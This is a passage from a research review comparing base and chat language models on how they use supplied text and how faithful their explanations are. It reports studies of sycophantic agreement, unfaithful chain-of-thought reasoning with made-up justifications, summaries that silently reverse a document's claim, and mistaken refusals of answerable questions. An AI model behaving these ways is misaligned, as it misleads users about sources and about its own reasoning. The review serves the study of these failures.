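Refusals explain much of the gap. When given a single TriviaQA passage that lacked the answer, Llama 2 Chat replied "NO-RES" 30.2% of the time, while the base model seldom did. A base model that ignored the instruction to reply "NO-RES" and recalled the right answer from memory scored a point. As Cuconasu and colleagues report in an appendix, the first passage contained an accepted answer for only 39.2% of the TriviaQA questions, yet Llama 2's base model answered 55.9% correctly. So for at least 16.7% of the questions,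 it gave a correct answer that was not in the passage.

When the researchers removed the option of replying "NO-RES", Llama 2's average lead on TriviaQA shrank from 17.9 points to 8.0, so more than half of the lead had come from the refusal instruction. Some refusals were mistakes. One passage named Windows Easy Transfer as an alternative to a Microsoft migration tool, and Mistral's base model correctly extracted the name, but the chat version with its template replied "NO-RES". When the answer was missing, Mistral's chat version refused up to 43.0% of the time, while Falcon's rarely did.

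Accuracy alone doesn't show how much a model used the passages, because the base models also remembered more of the answers. Cuconasu and colleagues also tested the models without passages, which shows how much the passages helped. The table compares TriviaQA accuracy with no passages and with ten, in the version without the refusal option.

| Model | Base | Chat, no template | Chat, with template |
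|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 55.6% → 64.3% | 37.3% → 57.7% | 41.7% → 43.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 57.4% → 66.8% | 25.5% → 61.5% | 54.9% → 56.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.7% → 67.9% | 47.2% → 61.3% | 49.3% → 59.9% |
| Falcon 7B | 41.1% → 45.5% | 27.8% → 38.4% | No fixed template |

Without the template, every chat model gained more from the passages than its base model did, though a model with a lower starting score also has more to gain. With the template, the two Llama chat models gained almost nothing. Adding the template's few markers to the prompt can therefore reverse which model in a pair appears to make better use of a text.

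Cuconasu and colleagues attribute the low scores with the template to wordy answers. On Natural Questions they stopped every answer after 15 tokens. An opening such as "Based on the provided documents, the answer is" uses most of those tokens, so the limit may have cut some answers off before the relevant word. Llama 2 Chat with its template scored 3.4% on those questions with one passage and less than 2% with more. The limit can't be the whole explanation, because in a later test that allowed 200 tokens, the same model scored only 12.9% with ten passages, compared with 35.8% for its base model.

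That later test asked each model to follow its answer with a "Proof" taken from the passages, and the prompt included one worked example. Base models were again more accurate, this time in every pair. The researchers also checked how often the model's proof contained the answer. With one TriviaQA passage, the proof contained it for 37.2% of questions with Llama 2's base model and 43.2% with the chat version without its template. With ten passages, the base model had the higher rate, at 47.1% compared with 28.9%. Mistral's results followed the same pattern.

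This check comes close to measuring invented reasons, but it doesn't compare the proof with the passages. Cuconasu and colleagues acknowledge that a proof can contain the answer without coming from the passages, so a made-up quotation could pass. A genuine proof could also fail if the model added an introductory phrase to its answer, which puts the wordier chat models at a disadvantage.

### Text that contradicts what the model knows

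Cuconasu and colleagues used real passages, which mostly agreed with what the models had learned. Three studies from 2026 instead gave false or irrelevant statements to matched pairs of base and chat models.

For *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, researchers combined 3,462 facts with 19 ways of contradicting them, such as a plain statement that London is the capital of France, an appeal to an atlas, or a remark that "my brother believes" it. They then asked two questions. A model counted as following the statement only if it denied that Paris was the capital and also affirmed that London was. They discarded inconsistent answers and calculated

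context-following rate = C / (C + M)

where C is the number of times the model followed the statement and M is the number of times it kept to the original fact.

Most base models followed the false statements at least as often as their chat versions did. Qwen3-8B was a clear exception, because its chat version agreed 18.1% more than its base model did. In the smallest Llama pair, the base model was more responsive than the chat version to statements worded as certain or uncertain, but less responsive to statements attributed to a source.

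The researchers counted only facts that the model could already give correctly, so that a lack of knowledge would not be mistaken for agreement. This is sensible, but the two models in a pair may have been judged on different facts as a result. The researchers left out Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which could answer only 383 of the 65,778 items correctly.

A low context-following rate is also the right result for some of the 19 wordings. The remark about the brother reports his opinion without endorsing it. Another wording says London is the capital of France only if Berlin is not the capital of Germany, a condition that is false. A model that still answers "Paris" has interpreted both sentences correctly. These two wordings were among the least persuasive across all the models, so part of the gap between base and chat models could be because the chat models read the text more accurately.

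Pandere and colleagues gave both models in each pair the same tokens, with no template and no worked examples. A typical prompt was "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball. Lionel Messi plays the sport of". The longer version said that Messi was a professional basketball player, drafted into the NBA and celebrated for his play on the court. The table shows how often each model answered with the false fact, with the base model listed first.

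| Pair | One false sentence | Coherent false passage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% → 26.3% | 98.3% → 95.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% → 22.0% | 100% → 87.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% → 36.9% | 99.7% → 99.2% |

Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning makes models more likely to reject bare contradictions, but that a fluent passage can still sway them. They consider rejecting an unsupported falsehood the well-calibrated response. The same tendency could also lead a model to reject a true update stated in a single sentence, and they suggest that retrieval systems might need to give the model fuller evidence.

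Copying could also explain the base models' results. The short prompt consists of a sentence followed by the beginning of the same sentence, so "basketball" is the obvious way to finish it, just as "Ann had lunch" was the obvious way to finish Chan and colleagues' prompts. A base model can complete the pattern without treating the statement as evidence. The longer prompts differ in coherence, but they also repeat the false answer three to five times and end with an explicit question. Either change might have helped to close the gap.

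Liu and Chu's experiment has a useful control for this because some of the added text was true but irrelevant. Before asking which country Tokyo is in, they told the model either that Paris is part of France or that Tokyo is part of France. The table shows the share of correct answers to 297 questions of this kind, again with the base model first.

| Text before the question | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
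|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0%, 80.8% | 79.4%, 79.2% | 67.4%, 80.8% |
| True, about something else | 7.6%, 74.3% | 44.7%, 73.0% | 54.4%, 81.4% |
| False, about the subject | 29.3%, 69.0% | 22.4%, 55.3% | 38.1%, 64.6% |

The Llama pair gives the fairest comparison, since both models were equally accurate without any added text. The irrelevant sentence about Paris lowered the base model's accuracy by 34.7 points and the chat model's by 6.2. The chat model was better at identifying the sentence as irrelevant to the question, or at least at not repeating it. Scepticism can't explain the difference, because the sentence was true.

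Liu and Chu also tried a third kind of text, the model's own earlier answer to the same question. Averaged over all three kinds, accuracy loss fell from 25.5 points in the base model to 15.3 in the chat model for Gemma, from 31.9 to 9.5 for Llama, and from 13.5 to 4.5 for Mistral. But when given its own earlier answer, Gemma's chat version lost 27.6 points, more than it lost when given a false statement, while the base model's score hardly changed.

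Tuning had a more mixed effect on opinions. On 130 questions from the World Values Survey, Liu and Chu checked whether an opinion in the prompt changed the model's stated view. The chat versions of Llama and Mistral were more consistent than their base models, but Gemma's was less consistent.

Including a sentence in the prompt also makes the model more likely to produce that sentence, an effect Liu and Chu call contextual entrainment. They measured it as the average rise in the log-probability of the sentence's tokens. For the factual questions, the rise was 2.42 in Gemma's base model and 2.32 in its chat version, with similarly small differences in the other two pairs. The supplied text therefore made repetition more likely in the chat models by nearly as much as in the base models, but it changed the chat models' answers much less often.

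### The same attention heads at different strengths

These differences could arise because post-training builds new mechanisms for choosing between the prompt and memory, or because it adjusts mechanisms that pretraining had already produced. Chan and colleagues warn against assuming that a mechanism found in a base model also operates in its chat version. Pandere and colleagues checked this for the choice between a false statement and a remembered fact.

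They looked at attention heads, the components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each head, they estimated how much a small change in its output would alter

L = score("basketball") − score("football")

A head with a large effect on L helps determine which of the two answers the model gives. The researchers compared the ten most influential heads in each base model with the ten in its chat version. They measured overlap as the number of heads on both lists divided by the number of distinct heads across the two lists. Nine shared heads give an overlap of 9/11, or 0.82, and eight give 8/12, or 0.67. The overlaps for all three pairs fell between those two figures, whereas random lists would rarely exceed 0.05.

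A separate ranking method produced overlaps of 0.60 for Qwen, 0.74 for Llama and 0.82 for Gemma. The researchers had decided in advance to treat anything above 0.6 as high, so Qwen is at the threshold. The connections between components changed more than the heads did, with overlaps of 0.39 for Qwen, 0.54 for Gemma and 0.61 for Llama. Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning "gates" the existing mechanism, meaning that it changes how strongly the same heads act.

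To confirm that these heads influence the answer, the researchers neutralized the five that most favoured the prompt, replacing each head's output with its average. The share of answers that followed the false sentence fell from 87.0% to about 4% in Gemma's base model, and from 36.9% to about 3% in the chat version. This suggests that both models relied on largely the same heads to follow the false sentence. Neutralizing five random heads from the same part of the network had almost no effect. The reductions were smaller in the Llama and Qwen pairs, though still much larger than those from random heads.

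Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, found that heads also carried over in a case where a user's opinion sways the model. In sycophantic agreement, a model that can answer a question correctly switches to a wrong answer because the user prefers it. The researchers ran each question with and without the user's opinion. They then copied the output of one head at a time from the run without the opinion into the run with it, and calculated

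recovery = (Δ_patched − Δ_opinion) / (Δ_plain − Δ_opinion)

where Δ is the score of the correct answer minus the score of the user's answer. Recovery is 0 if replacing the head makes no difference and 1 if it completely undoes the effect of the opinion.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the heads with the largest effects fell into two groups. Those in earlier layers carried the user's opinion, and those in later layers retrieved the answer the model then gave. The researchers repeated the analysis on the base model, where they had to drop the chat template. They also replaced "I believe the answer is (B)" with "The answer is (B)", because a base model has no settled convention that "I" refers to a user. The chat model received the same new wording but kept its template.

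The base and chat models shared seven of their ten strongest opinion heads and nine of their ten strongest retrieval heads. The retrieval heads had nearly identical effects before and after tuning. The ten strongest opinion heads in the chat model had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. Chen, Ying and colleagues conclude that post-training amplifies the heads that carry an opinion and leaves answer retrieval essentially unchanged.

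This doesn't necessarily contradict Pandere and colleagues, who found that tuned models were less easily led by a false statement. The recovery measure uses only the questions on which the opinion changed the model's preferred answer. It shows how much of that change each head could undo, not how often the opinion changes the answer. A larger effect for each head may mean that fewer heads carry the opinion, even if the opinion has no more influence overall. The template may also have contributed, since only the chat model received it.

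Both studies suggest that post-training mostly adjusts tendencies the base model already has. That evidence comes from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters choosing between two ready-made answers. Inventing a premise, such as Maria's 9:15 appointment, may involve quite different attention heads.

### From following a passage to inventing a premise

These results don't support a general claim that chat models rely more on memory (parametric knowledge) than base models do. When the prompt contradicted what a model knew, chat models usually relied on memory more than base models did. When the passages lacked the answer, Llama 2's chat version relied on memory less than its base model, partly because it sometimes refused to answer. Both findings are consistent with base models tending to give the most likely short answer, which they copy from the prompt if it offers one and recall from memory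 otherwise.

The clinic passage omits Maria's reason for leaving, so it resembles a retrieved passage that lacks the answer more than a false claim about Messi. If chat models that refuse when an answer is missing also refuse when a reason is missing, they should do modestly better than base models here. They could still invent a reason, since Llama 2 Chat failed to reply "NO-RES" about 70% of the time when its only passage lacked the answer, even though it was explicitly instructed to. A user who asks about Maria is unlikely to tell the model to say when the text gives no reason.

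It is also unclear whether resisting a false passage is a fault. "Football" is the better answer if the user wants to know which sport Messi plays, but the wrong one if they want to know what the passage claims. Pandere and colleagues did not specify either task in their prompts, so their results can't show whether a model was right to reject the passage or failed to use it.

True statements that the model could not have learned in pretraining would better distinguish scepticism from neglect of the prompt. A sceptical model should accept a statement such as "the clinic opens at 9:00", because it knows nothing to the contrary, while a model that neglects the prompt might overlook it. Pandere and colleagues are careful to say that their chat models rejected false text, not that they ignored true text. Of the passages used in these comparisons, Cuconasu and colleagues' come closest to such a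 test, and the result depended on the template.

None of the comparisons counts invented premises, and most of them score only a word, a name or a "yes". Under that scoring, a chat model that correctly answers "football" and then justifies it with a match that never took place would score higher than a base model that answers "basketball" and adds nothing. Scoring only short answers also misses changes that a model makes to a source without saying so, which Zahraei and colleagues study.

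Asking both models for reasons would fill this gap, but researchers would need a fair point at which to stop the base model's output. Without one, the output might continue into another question about another patient, and researchers would count invented details that were not part of the reasons for the first answer.

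## Base and chat versions compared on the reasons they give

Several groups have asked both base and chat models to give reasons. Most put worked examples in the prompt. These examples show a base model where an explanation should end, but they also influence how much it explains.

### Early instruction-tuned models

Ye and Durrett ran their synthetic reading task on four models. OPT and GPT-3 were base models, while OpenAI had trained InstructGPT and its successor, text-davinci-002, on instructions and human annotations.

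A typical passage says that Christopher agrees with Kevin, Mary hangs out with Danielle, and Kevin and Danielle are both students. The question is who hangs out with a student, and the correct explanation is "Danielle is a student and Mary hangs out with Danielle." Sixteen examples in the prompt taught the models this format, so software could check whether an explanation was grounded by looking for each half of it in the passage. An ungrounded explanation contains a reason that the passage doesn't state, so counting ungrounded explanations is close to counting invented premises directly.

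The table shows how often each model's explanations were grounded and how often they supported its answer. Each cell gives the result when the model explained first, then the result when it answered first.

| Model | Type | Grounded | Supports the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | Base | 77.2%, 64.0% | 47.2%, 81.2% |
| GPT-3 | Base | 59.2%, 52.4% | 64.8%, 83.2% |
| InstructGPT | Tuned | 72.8%, 51.6% | 64.8%, 95.2% |
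| text-davinci-002 | Tuned | 91.6%, 83.2% | 85.2%, 96.4% |

The figures only partly support Ye and Durrett's conclusion that instruction tuning improves grounding. InstructGPT did better than GPT-3 when it explained before answering, but no better when it answered first, and OPT beat InstructGPT in both cases. Only text-davinci-002 was clearly ahead of the base models. OpenAI had not disclosed how that model differed from InstructGPT, so Ye and Durrett were reluctant to draw scientific conclusions from its results.

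Text-davinci-002's better grounding may also come largely from better reading comprehension. When the models answered before explaining, text-davinci-002 got 81.6% of the questions right and InstructGPT 54.8%. A wrong answer usually came with an ungrounded explanation. In 89.6% of cases, InstructGPT gave either a correct answer with a grounded explanation or a wrong answer with an ungrounded one.

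Tuning may have made ungrounded explanations more convincing. The totals imply that when InstructGPT answered first, at least 43.6% of its explanations supported the answer without being grounded. For GPT-3, the totals put the rate between 30.8% and 47.6%, so the two models' true rates could be equal. But if InstructGPT's rate was higher, readers would have found its inventions harder to spot, because the reasons fitted the answers.

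The order of answer and explanation mattered about as much as the tuning. All four models gave fewer grounded explanations when they answered before explaining, and InstructGPT's rate fell by 21 points. Kartáč and colleagues saw something similar in their travel dialogues, where models stated a conclusion and then listed data to fit it. A chat model that has learned to open with a direct answer could invent more reasons from that habit alone. The four-model experiment can't show which models would give reasons without being asked, since the prompt always required an explanation.

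### Testing explanations by inserting a word

Siegel and colleagues ran the largest comparison, of 75 models, made up of 34 matched pairs and seven proprietary chat models. They used three datasets. In e-SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. In ECQA, it answers common-sense questions with five options, and in ComVE, it picks which of two sentences violates common sense.

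As in the "greyish" building example, an explanation fails if it leaves out an impactful word, meaning an inserted word that changed the answer. The inserted words were random adjectives and adverbs. Most read badly, so the researchers had a chat model judge how natural they sounded and kept the top 5%. They tested 20,000 insertions per dataset, and counted an explanation as mentioning the inserted word if it contained any word with the same stem.

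In one e-SNLI problem, a teacher in a museum warns her students to be quiet. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct was certain that this neither entailed nor contradicted the statement that she wanted her class to enjoy a field trip. When "enjoy" became "exultantly enjoy", the model put 97.2% of its probability on "contradiction". The model explained that the warning contradicted the idea of the students exultantly enjoying the trip, so the explanation passed.

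Atanasova and colleagues proposed the Counterfactual Test in 2023. It measures the share of insertions that change the answer which the explanations also mention. Siegel and colleagues introduced the phi-CCT to penalize explanations that mention everything. It is the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it.

phi-CCT = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

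Here a is the number of impactful words the explanations mention and b is the number they leave out. For the words that made no difference, c is the number mentioned and d is the number left out. The score is 1 if the explanations mention exactly the words that mattered, and about 0 if the mentions are unrelated to impact.

Suppose researchers make 100 one-word insertions and 10 of them change the answer. A concise explainer mentions 6 of those 10 words and 9 of the other 90. A verbose explainer mentions 9 of the 10 and 45 of the other 90.

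| Explainer | a | b | c | d | Counterfactual Test | phi-CCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 6 | 4 | 9 | 81 | 0.60 | 450 / 1,071 = 0.42 |
| Verbose | 9 | 1 | 45 | 45 | 0.90 | 360 / 1,495 = 0.24 |

The verbose explainer scores better on the Counterfactual Test and the concise one scores better on the phi-CCT, and both results are valid. The verbose explainer leaves out fewer of the inserted words that mattered to the answer, but five out of six of the inserted words it mentions were irrelevant.

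The phi-CCT also depends on how many insertions are impactful. In the next table, the concise explainer always mentions 60% of impactful words and 10% of the others, while the verbose one always mentions 90% and 50%.

| Share of insertions that change the answer | Concise phi-CCT | Verbose phi-CCT |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 10% | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| 90% | 0.30 | 0.35 |

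When impactful words are rare, as they usually are, the phi-CCT heavily penalizes any explanation that mentions many words. On ComVE, only 1.4% of the insertions changed the answer of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct.

Siegel and colleagues therefore proposed a third measure, F-AUROC. They asked each chat model for explanations at five levels of detail, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive". For each level, they plotted the share of impactful words mentioned against the share of other words mentioned, then measured the area under the curve. A score of 0.5 means the explanations give no information about which words mattered, and a score of 1 is perfect. If the two explainers above were one model following two different instructions, it would score about 0.81 and would not be penalized for either style.

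The researchers applied this measure only to chat models, because they could not vary a base model's explanations by telling it to be brief. The comparison of base and chat models therefore lacks the measure that best accounts for length.

### What the matched pairs showed

On the phi-CCT, base models gave the most faithful explanations for e-SNLI, while chat models gave the most faithful ones for ECQA. Siegel and colleagues suggest that explanation length may account for much of this difference.

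The base models' prompts contained ten examples with human-written explanations, and the models wrote explanations of about the same length as those. The human explanations in e-SNLI were shorter than the ones chat models wrote on their own, while those in ECQA were longer. The table shows whether base or chat models had the higher figure on each measure.

| Measure | e-SNLI | ECQA |
|---|---|---|
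| Length of explanation | Chat | Base |
| Impactful words mentioned (Counterfactual Test) | Chat | Base |
| Other inserted words mentioned | Chat | Base |
| phi-CCT | Base | Chat |

On both datasets, the wordier models did better on the Counterfactual Test and the terser ones did better on the phi-CCT, as in the worked example. One could therefore argue from these results that either type of model is more faithful, by choosing a dataset and a metric.

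In a further condition, the researchers gave the chat models human-written explanations as examples too, and the length of the models' explanations moved towards that of the examples. This supports the account based on length, and much of the difference between base and chat models may therefore come from the contents of the prompt. A more direct test would be to give the base models short examples in one run and long ones in another, and check whether their ranking against the chat models reversed.

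For Qwen 2.5, the researchers also plotted base and chat models of the same size on one graph. The two often lay on the same curve, with one mentioning more words than the other, both those that had mattered and those that had not. Tuning let users control how much the model said, but did not clearly make its explanations better or worse at picking out what had mattered. Larger models were better at this than smaller ones.

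Size also strongly affected another kind of explanation. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten chat models to edit a text just enough to change their own answer. Each doubling in size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. Comparing a large chat model with a small base model would therefore be unfair, a problem that matched pairs avoid.

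### Plausible reasons that happen to be right

The base models did surprisingly well, given that they were imitating explanations people had written for human judgements and nothing in their prompts showed them how to report on their own decisions. Siegel and colleagues suggest that if a problem has one natural solution and the model is good enough to find it, the explanation a person would give may also be true of the model. The model can then get a high score without reporting anything about itself.

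Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, provide a way to estimate how much of an explanation's value comes from such general plausibility. They first measured whether a chat model's explanation helps another model predict what it will do next. For example, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model then predicts the first one's answer for a slightly different patient, with and without seeing the explanation. The score is

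gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A gain of 100% means the explanation removed every prediction error. Across 18 chat models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%.

The researchers then replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models, and by even less for the other four families. Most of the predictive value therefore came from reasons that another capable model could have supplied, though the small drop suggests that models have some knowledge of their own decisions.

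These explanations could also mislead. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predicting models got the answer wrong after reading the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It chose to stay on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, which went against the principle it had cited.

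Mayne and colleagues included no base models in their main experiment, although their smaller analysis of Olmo 3 checkpoints suggests that faithfulness may increase during post-training. They also criticize tests that insert random words, because the resulting sentences can be irrelevant or unlike anything a user would write. Their own test uses records from real datasets that differ in one or two features, such as a patient's age.

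A more basic limitation of inserting words is that the test doesn't detect invented premises. Suppose researchers change the clinic passage to say that Maria waited "impatiently", and the model's answer changes. The model explains that Maria waited impatiently and had to leave because her appointment was not until 9:15. This explanation passes the test because it mentions the inserted word, even though the model invented the appointment.

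The check for the inserted word is also crude. It counts an explanation that calls the word irrelevant as mentioning it, but misses one that uses a synonym. Siegel and colleagues tried using language models for this check, but early results suggested that the models would introduce their own errors.

### Whether the answer and the explanation use the same words

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) compared five matched pairs without inserting anything. Its measure, CC-SHAP, hides different parts of the input and records how the probability of the model's answer changes, to estimate how much each word or word fragment contributes to that answer. It does the same for the explanation, then compares the two patterns. A score of 1 means the answer and the explanation depend on the input in the same way, and −1 means they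 depend on it in opposite ways.

The researchers used 100 examples from each of five tasks. The table gives each model's average score across the five tasks when it explained its answer afterwards.

| Pair | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −0.09 | 0.06 |
| Llama 2 13B | −0.10 | 0.14 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.14 | 0.14 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The chat model scored higher on self-consistency than its base model in 22 of the 25 comparisons. When the models reasoned before they answered, the chat model scored higher in 17 of 25, and Falcon 7B's chat version scored lower than its base model on average. Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that chat models tend to be more self-consistent than base models, except in the Falcon family.

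Other tests of the same models gave conflicting results. In one, the researchers suggested a wrong answer to see whether the model would be swayed without admitting it. On e-SNLI, Llama 2 7B passed 1% of the time and its chat version 38%. In another, they inserted a mistake into the model's reasoning to see whether its answer would change. The base model passed this test 58% of the time and the chat version 18%. A model can fail the second test because it didn't need the written reasoning to reach its answer, which is a different fault from hiding an influence.

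Parcalabescu and Frank argue that all of these tests, including their own, measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. A model could produce its answers and explanations through separate internal processes that happen to agree, so passing a test shows only that nobody has yet found an input on which the two processes disagree.

The comparison also puts base models at a disadvantage because its prompts contained no worked examples, and Siegel and colleagues note that base models need examples to produce coherent explanations. On e-SNLI, the base versions of Llama 2 and Mistral were right between 23% and 33% of the time, while guessing would be right a third of the time. Parcalabescu and Frank also describe opening every conversation with the Llama 2 models by telling them they were a helpful chat assistant. Some of the base models' low scores may reflect text that was not a real attempt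 at either an answer or an explanation, so the chat models' 22 wins are weaker evidence in their favor than they first appear.

### Opposite questions with the same answer

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) looked for made-up reasons more directly in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* by asking models pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?" If a model answers "no" to both, at least one of its arguments must be wrong, even if each looks sensible alone.

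For example, when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always answered "no". It gave the correct reason that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. When the researchers asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it again answered "no" 63% of the time. Many of these answers replaced the hemisphere argument with the claim that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents.

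The experiment used 4,834 pairs of questions about places, people, books, films and similar subjects, with ten answers to each question. A model could give a contradictory pair of answers by chance, so the researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to that type of question leaned towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5 points.
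- It did worse on the question whose correct answer went against that leaning.

The base model Llama 3.1 70B gave unfaithful answers to 3.25% of the pairs (95% confidence interval 2.76% to 3.74%), compared with 2.09% (1.70% to 2.49%) for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The intervals do not overlap. Across all 15 chat models and settings, the rate ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small reasoning budget to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini. Four had higher rates than the base model, and eleven had lower rates.

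Arcuschin and colleagues infer that this behaviour can't come only from RLHF teaching models to please users. That seems right, since the base model did it too. It is harder to say whether post-training reduced the problem, because the study tested only one base model and compared it with a Llama chat model from a later release. The base model's prompt also contained five examples of reasoning written by that chat model. It was therefore imitating a chat model, whereas the base models in the word-insertion experiment were imitating people. With human-written examples, its rate might have been higher or lower.

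The unfaithful answers took two main forms. In some, the model switched arguments, as with the salt flat. In others, it changed the facts, for instance by giving a film different release dates in its answers to the two questions. The changed dates are close to invented premises, because the model offers a false fact as a reason. But these questions came with no passage, so the false facts are factual errors rather than departures from a supplied text.

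The researchers acknowledge that reversing a question might lead a model to recall different facts, which could explain the different answers. But they could partly predict Llama 3.3's leaning towards "yes" or "no" from its internal activations before it began to reason. They also found cases in which a model cited the same facts for both versions of a question but argued from them differently. They did not run the prediction test on the base model, so they can't say whether its leaning also came before its reasons.

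Overall, the length of a model's reasoning had almost no correlation with its unfaithfulness (0.009). Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a partial exception, since its unfaithfulness rate rose from 0.04% to 0.25% when its reasoning budget increased from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens. It said at least once that it lacked the information to answer on 27.1% of the questions with the smaller budget, but on only 6.5% with the larger one. The researchers read its answers and found that, with the larger budget, it sometimes made up reasons for a "yes" or "no" on questions it had declined to answer with the smaller one.

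The researchers also told five chat models that they could answer "N/A" if neither "yes" nor "no" was clearly correct. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate fell from 7.42% to 4.76% and ChatGPT-4o's from 0.49% to 0.06%. GPT-4o-mini's hardly changed, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose slightly. They did not test either Llama model this way, so it is unknown whether the base model would have used the option.

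## What each stage of post-training does

Some developers release checkpoints from between the stages of post-training, as well as the base and chat models, so researchers can run the same test on each and see which stage changed a behaviour. Comparing two consecutive checkpoints shows what a stage did to a model that had already been through the earlier stages, but the same stage might affect a base model differently.

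### Summaries of documents that contradict the model

Zahraei and colleagues compared checkpoints of Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 using a dataset they call FaithConflict. It contains 940 pairs of documents, averaging 264 words each, that present a claim as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions. The two documents in a pair differ only in the claim. The "confirming" version makes a claim that models accept, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun, and the "opposing" version makes one they reject, such as that the Sun orbits the Earth. The model has to summarize each document in one sentence.

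A summary counts as faithful if it reports the claim unchanged, with or without a clearly separate disclaimer. A chat model did the scoring. On a sample of 100 summaries, it agreed every time with the majority of five human annotators about whether a summary was faithful. The main measure is

FaithGap = % of confirming documents summarized faithfully − % of opposing documents summarized faithfully

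After DPO, for example, Tülu 3 8B faithfully summarized 96.2% of the confirming documents and 70.1% of the opposing ones, a FaithGap of 26.1 percentage points. The table shows the gap after each stage.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

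These models summarized at least 95.9% of the confirming documents faithfully at every stage, so they could do the task. The gap grew during DPO in all four models, and RLVR then changed it by less than four points in either direction.

How much the gap grew depended on the subject. In Tülu 3 70B, DPO raised it from 7.5 to 63.4 points on what Zahraei and colleagues call "safety" content (health misinformation, pseudoscience and stereotypes) and from 5.7 to 21.0 on "capability" content (mathematics and plain facts). The gap stayed near zero on "subjective" content, such as contested political and historical questions. Errors in mathematics, such as a wrong derivative, aren't dangerous, so caution about harmful content can't easily explain the increase there.

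Zahraei and colleagues say that SFT introduces a modest gap, but they did not measure the FaithGap of any base model. Some or all of the 4.2 to 12.3 points they found after SFT may have existed before post-training.

### From hedging to silent reversal

DPO also changed how summaries failed. In a silent reversal, the summary states the opposite of the document's claim without indicating the change. After SFT, 90.9% of Tülu 3 70B's summaries of safety content were faithful and 6.2% were silent reversals. After DPO, 36.3% were faithful and 46.9% were silent reversals.

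This model rarely hedged its summaries of safety content after SFT (2.3%), and it hedged more often after DPO (4.9%). These figures don't support Zahraei and colleagues' conclusion that DPO trains away the hedges and disclaimers that would have made the change visible. DPO made the model act on its disagreement with a document much more often, but the model had seldom signalled that disagreement even before DPO.

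The researchers distinguish these failures from hallucination because the model suppresses or alters something in the source instead of fabricating something absent from it. That distinction is hard to maintain for silent reversals. One document claimed that nuclear radiation always causes immediate death at any dose. GPT-4o's summary said a study involving more than 91 experts had found consistent evidence against this claim. The document reported the opposite result, and the researchers had explicitly told the model to report only what the document stated. Someone who cited that study as a reason to think low doses are survivable would be relying on an invented premise, even though the conclusion is true.

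The rate of silent reversals doesn't measure how often models invent premises, because a summary doesn't give a reason for an answer. Another version of the test came closer to measuring this. The model had to say whether the document supported or contradicted the claim and explain its answer in one sentence. To justify a wrong answer of "contradict", it would have had to misdescribe the document or bring in outside knowledge. Zahraei and colleagues scored the answers for faithfulness but did not report what the explanations cited.

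The documents' authoritative style also matters. Seven models produced only two silent reversals in 4,592 responses to 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation. The models were still often unfaithful, mainly because they weakened the posts' claims.

### Calling the source fiction or misinformation

When the researchers asked models to reason before summarizing, some gave explicit reasons for not reporting a claim. Claude Sonnet 4.6 argued in 65.1% of its reasoning about opposing documents that the document was misinformation, satire, a fabrication or some kind of test. DeepSeek-V3 did this in 5.3% of cases and GPT-4o in 1.5%. Claude also described the source as fictional, satirical or hypothetical in 36.7% of its summaries.

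These judgements resemble invented premises, because the model justifies departing from the text with something the text doesn't state. But the models were right that the documents were fabricated, since the researchers had built them from templates and the studies in them never took place. A model could also have inferred this from the writing, and one noted in its reasoning that a document contained no specific data.

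Claude was also suspicious of documents whose claims were true. It summarized 99.0% of the confirming documents faithfully when it answered directly, but only 42.4% when it reasoned first. Even when it was suspicious of a true claim, it was right that the study was not real. Genuine studies with surprising results would make a better test, because a model that called one of them fabricated would be giving a false reason with no basis in the text. The Reddit posts wouldn't work for this because they really were misinformation.

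This evidence also doesn't show which stage of training is responsible, because the researchers did not classify the reasoning of the SFT and DPO checkpoints. In its summaries, Tülu 3 almost never described a document as fictional, before or after DPO.

### How much preference tuning contributes

The growth during DPO was much less consistent when Zahraei and colleagues gave the models other tasks with the same documents. The table shows the FaithGap after SFT and after DPO.

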